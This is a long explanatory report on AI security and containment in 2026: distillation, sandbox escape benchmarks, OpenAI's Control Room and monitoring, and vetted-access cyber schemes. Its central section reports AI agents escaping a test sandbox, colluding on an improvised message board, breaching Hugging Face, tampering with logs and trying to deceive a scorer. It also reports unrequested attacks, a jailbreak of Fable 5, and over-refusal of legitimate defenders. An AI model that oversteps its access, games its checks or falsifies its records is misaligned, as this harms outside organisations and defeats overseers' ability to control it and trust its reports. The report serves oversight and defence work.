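A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of the original's answers. The copy may lack the safeguards around the original. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods, and its experts agreed they didn't know how well such AI-specific attacks would work.

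Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the copier only needs to be a customer. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers. If the developer limits each account to 1,000 requests per day, collecting them would take 27 years with one account but ten days with 1,000 accounts. The answers might total 20 gigabytes of text, a fiftieth of our one-terabyte file, and the developer would have sent all of it through its normal service.

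RAND recommends limits on each set of credentials at SL3 and above, but the example shows that these work only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together. That requires the same monitoring across accounts that catches other large-scale misuse. Identity checks make it harder to open a thousand accounts. Developers can also withhold the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does with some of its models, so that a copier sees only the final answers. Each of these measures makes copying harder, but a developer that sells access to a model's answers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them to train another model.

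The strongest models are already being distilled, as the case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report showed. A distilled copy may fall well short of the original, so stealing the weights is still worse. But distillation lets a competitor partly catch up without breaking in, so even perfect security preserves less of a developer's lead.

### Agents with staff access

Agents with tool access are a new kind of insider. Developers use their own agents to write code, run experiments and fix faults, and the agents need credentials to do this. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report that such an agent reads might get what a bribed employee could provide. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have screened it for planted content. They admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated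 attackers.

The agent might also misuse its access without any attacker. Anthropic found that, in very rare cases, Claude Opus 4.6 used credentials in ways its user had not intended. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage very low, and its reviewers found nothing in actual use that would significantly contribute to a catastrophe, but it warned that its follow-up investigations might miss subtler misbehaviour. The incidents were minor, but a company that gives thousands of agents access to its systems can expect even rare mistakes to happen regularly.

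Some of the measures against human thieves also work on agents. The cap on outgoing data applies to any sender, and an agent in an enclave can't run code that the company hasn't signed. Two-person approval should require at least one human, since a second copy of the same model may share the first one's faults. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by "both human and AI" insiders. The SL5 draft also treats misaligned models as a threat, but its first version has no measures designed specifically for them.

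Capable models also change what outside attackers can do. In defining its security levels, RAND assumes that only states have large numbers of unpublished software flaws to exploit. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* states that the time between a flaw's discovery and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If models give criminals capabilities that once required a state agency, a company that stays at SL3 may stop fewer criminals each year.

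Defenders have the same models as attackers, and several advantages. They can search their own code before an attacker sees it, fix what they find and have software monitor their logs overnight. Anthropic's tests of its biological weapons filters show how well this can work. Its automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking two days at most. An attacker with similar software could presumably do much the same to a company that hadn't tested its own defenses first.

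Models help much less with vetting new engineers or with the slow physical work that Stein-Perlman wants companies to start early. The parts of SL5 that would stop a determined state depend heavily on this kind of work, so better models will probably improve developers' software before they make the weights safe from a state.

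## Do sandboxes and monitoring contain models that can execute code?

Sandboxes delay capable agents, but developers can't rely on sandboxes to contain them. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to block internet access and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't find evidence of its own involvement until nine days after the break-in began. Monitoring has since improved, and in September a newer system flagged another escape within 15 minutes. But most of the evidence for the newer system comes from OpenAI, and METR's audit covered an older version.

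### The layers around an agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its payroll program crashes. The agent has to run the program, change it and run it again, possibly hundreds of times, so nobody can approve every command beforehand. Instead, the company limits what the commands can access.

A sandbox would usually start with a container, which gives the agent its own files and a fixed share of the computer's memory and processing power, and hides everything else on the machine. All the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or one careless setting can let the agent out. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. An agent that escaped from a container inside a virtual machine would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the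 virtual machine from the real computer. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and to put containers inside it.

The payroll agent may also need to download extra software. If it can download from anywhere, it can probably send salary records anywhere too. Many companies therefore keep approved software on an internal server, so that agents don't have to contact the internet themselves. That server becomes part of the boundary, because every agent can reach it and it can reach the internet.

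Passwords and keys also need limits on how long they work and what they open. A key that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to an agent that finds it an hour later, but an agent could do a lot of damage with a key that works for a year and opens every payroll account. If each agent has its own key, investigators can also more easily work out which agent did what.

The remaining layers are for cases where an agent gets past the others. The company sends its logs to a machine that the agent can't write to, so an agent that takes over its own machine can't erase the evidence. Software, other models or people then check the logs for trouble. They need the means and authority to stop the agent, since an alert alone won't stop it.

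### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it had switched off the usual cyber classifiers to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents responsible ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

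Each agent had its own isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents got software packages through Artifactory, a storage service made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own systems and all the agents shared. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how this arrangement failed. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got out through Artifactory, using a flaw that JFrog hadn't known about.

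OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and copied four private code repositories.

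These counts are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, in which the agents looked for solutions to their tasks. METR found instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had figured out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, and they were trying to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

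Some of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Removing impossible tasks would probably have eliminated much of the agents' reason to escape, but this is difficult because it isn't always clear whether an attacker could exploit a given flaw.

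OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other notes in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
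| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 and 9 July | Got back onto the internet and took control of virtual machines | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | No further action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data |
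| 19 and 20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first but didn't know whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

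The June alert shows that detection alone was not enough. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the message board was. The rebuilt Artifactory kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours.

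OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents on 19 July. Its security tool raised the alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over a machine running one of the company's containers. Stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented both.

The incident also shows why agents shouldn't be able to alter their own logs. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. If it had, the investigators might have lacked a reliable record of what the agents did.

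### Misconfigured and defeated environments

Agents can escape an environment because it never isolated them properly or because they defeated its isolation. The July incident was mostly the second kind. The agents found previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI had made this easier by having them share an Artifactory service.

In Anthropic's best-known case, which it disclosed on 30 July, its models breached three outside organisations during cyber tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but the test environments were misconfigured and let them reach real ones. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unsanctioned actions by its models.

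AISI also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, spread across 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. The count is useful for measuring how often agents overstep, but it doesn't show whether the environments were misconfigured or the agents defeated them.

Misconfiguration should be the easier problem to fix. Before each test, a developer can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and refuse to start if the attempt succeeds. The developer can repeat the check during long tests, in case someone changes a setting. This check can't find unknown flaws, so the developer also needs other layers of containment that will hold if one fails.

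The distinction hardly matters to the affected organisations. It also doesn't excuse the agents, because a well-aligned agent that found an unexpected way onto the internet would leave it alone or report it. Incidents in misconfigured environments are therefore evidence of misalignment as well as careless engineering, though an agent might sometimes believe that a real organisation was part of the simulation.

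### Telling an agent to escape

Marchand and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, a test of how well agents can break out of containers. They placed each container inside a virtual machine and hid a short piece of text in the virtual machine's files. They told the agent to escape and find the text, but didn't tell it which weakness they had left in the container. An agent that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine, so the test was reasonably safe.

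The 18 tasks fall into five levels of difficulty, based on how long an experienced security professional would need. The easiest involve common configuration mistakes that take less than half an hour to exploit. Harder ones involve known flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs the containers. Each model attempted every task five times.

In the first round, GPT-5 escaped the sandbox in 50 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent, while smaller models escaped in under 20 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were good at exploiting the configuration mistakes and solved 40 per cent of the level 3 tasks, but no model solved any at levels 4 or 5. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27 per cent of runs, so newer models didn't always do better. Many runs cost around a dollar, so an agent could make many attempts cheaply.

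Marchand and colleagues published these results in March 2026 and soon had to update them. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 runs, or about 84 per cent. In the other 14, the agent crashed the sandbox while trying to escape, and the sandbox stopped responding. A crash like that would at least attract attention in a real system.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. The newer models could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones, and success generally rose with the number of tokens. So a model that fails to escape in a test with a small token budget may succeed when a developer lets it work for days.

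Marchand and colleagues put a known weakness in every SandboxEscapeBench container, told the agents to look for it and had nobody watching for suspicious activity, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained sandbox. They also didn't test whether agents could defeat a hypervisor. The results are good evidence that a container with an outdated kernel or a careless setting won't contain a leading model, and they support the advice to use virtual machines.

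Virtual machines need careful configuration too. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the test, models found four unintended routes to the hidden text, two of which relied on default login credentials left in the virtual machine. Specialists in sandbox security made this mistake, so a company setting up its first coding agent could too.

### Attacks that nobody requested

An agent's ability to escape matters less if it rarely tries. AISI has tested how often agents try in simulations where an agent has a legitimate cyber task but could also attack targets outside that task. In September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install, so one success can affect many organisations.

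OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in these simulations, so the figures don't show how often the public version of Astra would do this. They are still relevant to training and internal tests, where developers often switch classifiers off. Astra was between four and five times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to complete such an attack. It could have tried more often, succeeded more often when it tried, or both. Either way, a sandbox that was good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be good enough for Astra.

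OpenAI's investigation suggests training as one explanation for such behaviour. In one training task, the model had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such rewards can teach a model to probe its environment, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the model behind the July attack.

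Restrictions on the agent's task and tools also make a large difference. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that its Codex customers use. The model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its level in the plainer research set-up. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would cut 1,200 agents on a message board to 12. The change takes little effort, but 12 persistent agents might still find the same flaw.

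### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut research systems off from Artifactory and required virtual machines for research work that had run in containers. In August, during what it announced as a partial pause in training, it tested its research environments more aggressively and extended its monitoring.

By November OpenAI had gone further, committing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) to train its frontier models without live internet access. The models run in sandboxes with few privileges, virtual machines separate the sandboxes from the underlying computers, and a network perimeter cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These exercises should find some weaknesses before a model in training does, although the attacking models may miss the same weaknesses as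 the models being contained.

If a developer permits a list of websites instead of cutting off the internet, it has to judge every site on the list, because almost any useful website can hold planted instructions, store data or pass on a message. But a model trained without the live internet gets less practice at using it. OpenAI will have to relax the isolation at some point, because customers want agents that can browse.

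The company therefore depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether a model is aligned. Alignment and limits on particular actions become more important as it gives the model to staff and then to customers. This seems sensible as long as the company learns enough during training to justify giving each group access.

The monitoring itself has several stages. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that activation probes come first. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If something still looks wrong, investigating agents read the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI applies this to all frontier reinforcement learning, to tests and to its own staff's use of Codex. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in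 which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.)

OpenAI has also changed how its staff respond to alerts. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, the security, safety and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This may be the most important change, because OpenAI received warnings before the break-in and failed to act on them.

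### Stopping a run in 35 seconds

OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher who wants to start a job registers it with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to proceed.
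2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised.
3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends an order to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
4. The software running the model refuses all later requests from that job. This takes up to 35 seconds, because the system stores recent authorisations for a short time to cope with the number of requests.

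OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs. A stop command inside each job would depend on hundreds of people including it correctly. If Control Room fails, the system denies every request until Control Room is working again, so an attack that disabled it would halt research without letting any agents run unchecked.

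The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the agent could keep going for about an hour before it stopped. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents needed days to reach Hugging Face, but it would be too slow if an agent could steal or delete something important within minutes.

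Stopping the model also doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue to run, although it can get no more output from the model. A program that the agent had already installed on someone else's computer could presumably keep running too. Control Room works best with network isolation, which makes it harder for the agent to put programs on other computers.

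OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms, and it hasn't released independent tests of the system. The 35-second limit is plausible because the mechanism is simple, but outsiders can't tell how good the decisions behind it are.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With the new rule for handling alerts, staff should have had plenty of time to stop the test.

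The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it after studying the agents' behaviour in detail, and the company acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find similar cases. A monitor that catches an incident its designers have studied may not catch a different one. A replay also can't show how staff would have responded to an alert. They received one on 27 June, and the break-in still happened two weeks later.

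When the 30 minutes began also matters. Agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert "more than 30 hours" before the breach was therefore probably a response to the later escape on 9 July. If so, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would also have caught the agents' first contact with the internet.

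OpenAI had done a similar replay for another internal model earlier in 2026. It had taken that model out of use for going beyond its instructions to complete tasks, then built a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions and missed only minor ones. But the test used only a small set of cases, which OpenAI chose because the model had already misbehaved in them.

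The September incident is better evidence because nobody arranged it. During training, a model reached the live internet through a misconfigured part of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

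In July the agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate them properly, so a response within 18 minutes is a large improvement. But the isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began rebuilding it, this time because of an ordinary configuration mistake. One success also can't show what share of escapes the monitor catches, since OpenAI wouldn't know about any it missed.

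### METR's audit of coverage

A monitor can't catch anything in activity it doesn't receive. METR and Redwood Research examined this coverage at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with one researcher from each organisation working on OpenAI's premises. They estimated that the monitoring system could check between 75 and 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

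Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the serious incidents in the traffic it receives, and that incidents are equally common in the traffic it doesn't receive. With 75 per cent coverage, the low end of METR's range, it would catch about 68 per cent of all serious incidents (0.75 × 0.9). With 94 per cent coverage, the high end, it would catch about 85 per cent. Extending coverage from 75 to 94 per cent would therefore help more than perfecting the monitor at 75 per cent coverage, which would catch at most 75 per cent of incidents.

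METR also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

The audit describes the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the audit. OpenAI now reports that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If that is right, coverage should be much better than METR found. The September incident gives the claim some support, because the monitor caught it even though it happened in training. But an outside group would have to repeat the audit to establish how much of the remaining traffic the system covers.

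The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account of the audit, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker, but it also means that other companies can learn less from the findings and that the public has to trust both the evaluators and OpenAI's choice of what to withhold.

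### How long monitoring can be enough

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi welcomes monitoring as one layer of defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term solution for models that ignore their restrictions whenever this helps them finish a task. If a developer fixes each symptom but not the underlying tendency, the model's attempts to escape will get better over time, and the monitor will have to improve at least as quickly.

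Much of OpenAI's evidence supports this criticism. The model behind the July attack had learned to probe its environment because training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. A monitor can stop such a model after it misbehaves but doesn't remove its tendency to probe.

Monitoring can also help with the habit if developers use what it finds. OpenAI discovered the rewarded behaviour by searching old transcripts of the model's reasoning. It plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe actions, and to intervene in training when misaligned behaviour passes set thresholds. If this works, the monitor will have fewer escapes to catch in later models. The AISI result for Astra is a reason for caution, since Astra completed unrequested attacks more often than its predecessor, at least with its classifiers off.

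Current monitors also depend on models revealing their intentions. In July the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and deceiving the scorer, which made their behaviour easier to recognise afterwards. OpenAI calls this quality monitorability and measures it during training and before deployment. A model that reasoned less openly would be harder to monitor even if its behaviour were no worse. Developers would have to rely more on signs that don't depend on its reasoning, such as unexpected network connections, and on sandboxes that limit what it can reach.

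## Does limiting strong capabilities to vetted users work?

Limiting strong hacking capabilities to vetted users probably works, but only for some months at a time. During those months, defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Vetting is weak as a permanent barrier because open-weight models catch up and the wrong people sometimes get access. A few months' delay helps defenders much less against biological weapons.

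### One exploit, two customers

Suppose a hospital's security team learns of a flaw in the software that holds its patient records. Installing the fix would take the system down for a night, so the team first wants to know whether an attacker could use the flaw. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it on a test copy. A criminal who wants to extort the hospital needs the same exploit and might ask a model for it in the same words.

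A filter that sees only the request has to treat a hospital and an attacker alike if they ask for the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem about phishing emails, but a developer that vets users can get some of the missing context in advance, by checking the hospital once and then loosening the filter for its account. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies the company's scheme on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

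Even imperfect vetting can greatly reduce the share of users who are criminals. Suppose one in 100 people who want help with exploits is a criminal, and vetting approves 95 per cent of honest applicants and 5 per cent of criminals. About one in 1,900 approved users would then be a criminal (0.01 × 0.05 ÷ 0.941). But that user would have a model that refuses much less, so the developer still has to monitor approved accounts.

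### How a company gets approved

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the process in the most detail. Companies might pay a small penetration testing firm, for example, to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

1. The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration, which must be at least a year old. The person applying may also have to show photo identification and take a live selfie.
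2. It describes its work and supplies evidence, including two testers with recognised certificates and a recent report, contract or client reference.
3. It attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks.
4. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand is making reviews slower. An administrator then turns on access for up to 75 people from the team named in the application.
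5. Anthropic normally keeps records of the team's use to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw the access at any time.

The approval covers only the firm's own systems. Work for clients, which is presumably most of what the firm does, needs a second approval. In the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. Some requests, including those for extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

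After approving a user, the developer can remove the filters around a model or supply a version trained to refuse less. These options have very different effects. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models complied with requests for advanced hacking help, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
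|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. Lighter defensive work may have benefited more. Security researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, who had already passed a stricter check, were still refused on four requests in ten.

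Vetted users of OpenAI's Cyber models gain mostly permission and only a little extra skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to the Cyber model's shorter reports.

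### How the schemes changed during 2026

Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model generally, because it had yet to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs.

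A week later, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had begun in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anyone who proved their identity could use existing models with fewer refusals. Only customers who went through further checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

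In June Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. It did the same with version 5.1 in September and later with version 5.2. With Fable 5.2, flagged requests about hacking still usually go to Opus 4.8, but those about biology now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The public loses little outside those fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports similar scores for both versions on a test of scientific computing, 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos, with the safeguards accounting for the gap. This is a strong argument for the paired release, because a developer that can restrict two subjects doesn't have to withhold the whole model.

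In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, the lower of the two levels in its renamed scheme. At the end of November, Blue users still got Astra with its usual safeguards unless their organisation also had approval for the higher level, Daybreak Red. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's access levels in late 2026, taken from their pages for applicants.

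| Level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
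| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids, after a review with the US government |

The two companies' positions have partly reversed since April. Anthropic now offers Mythos models at all three of its access levels, so an independent researcher can apply for one, though it would have tighter safeguards than a professional attack team's version. OpenAI, which had talked of "democratized access", offers the less restricted version of Astra only to organisations.

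### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Public access returned on 1 July.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model could write the same demonstration.

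Anthropic had deliberately set its filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the bypass reached only into this safety margin. Anthropic may well be right, but its own product was at stake. It said at the time, in a statement Willison quoted, that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the bypass, by Anthropic's account, had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the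 Amazon bypass would have scored low on at least the first measure.

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, before the public regained access to Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Knowing who the users were evidently mattered more to the government than how strong the safeguards were. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement between the company and the administration a "fragile truce", so the same problem may recur for a developer that can't identify its users.

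### The wrong people in, the right people out

Vetting an organisation doesn't establish who is using its account. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, soon after Anthropic had limited the model to a few dozen organisations. Better filters on the public models would not have prevented this. The security measures that Anthropic now requires address this kind of failure more directly. A leaked password is much less useful if a thief also needs a physical security key or a company device. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. But Anthropic's applicants attest to many of their own measures, so a careless firm could promise measures that it doesn't carry out.

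An attacker could also keep applying, because Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each application from a front company independently has a 5 per cent chance of approval, ten applications would give it a 40 per cent chance of being approved (1 − 0.95^10). In practice, Anthropic can compare applications and should become suspicious well before the tenth, but the attacker can apply under a different name.

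Even when the user is honest, an agent with looser safeguards may exceed its instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual cyber classifiers. OpenAI later built tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring, but AISI found that Astra completed unrequested attacks in a different simulation. OpenAI advises vetted customers to keep agents in sandboxes and strongly encourages them to have another model review risky actions. Requiring both would be safer, at least for the most permissive models.

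Meanwhile, many legitimate defenders can't get the help they need. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Willison (2026) was unimpressed by OpenAI's April promise of open access because users who had already shown a government ID still had to apply again for the best tools. Someone who maintains a widely used program alone in the evenings may lack the time or documents to apply.

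Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, now also depend on which models they can get. OpenAI decides who gets Daybreak Red, although it wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many honest applicants it turns away.

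A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving defenders the model's results without direct access to it. If a small hospital's existing security software can use a restricted model to find flaws and suggest repairs, the hospital doesn't need to write exploits. It gets some of the benefit, and a criminal who breaks into its account can't give the model arbitrary instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to put the model into this kind of software, and OpenAI offers its cyber models through approved security companies.

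### What defenders have gained so far

Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control of a computer. It also found a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google has fixed. A technical chief at SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks.

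These are good signs, but they are counts and testimonials from companies that sell the models. Nobody has published a comparison of similar organisations with and without access, or an estimate of how many attacks the schemes prevented. A flaw also remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security bodies expect organisations to be "overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

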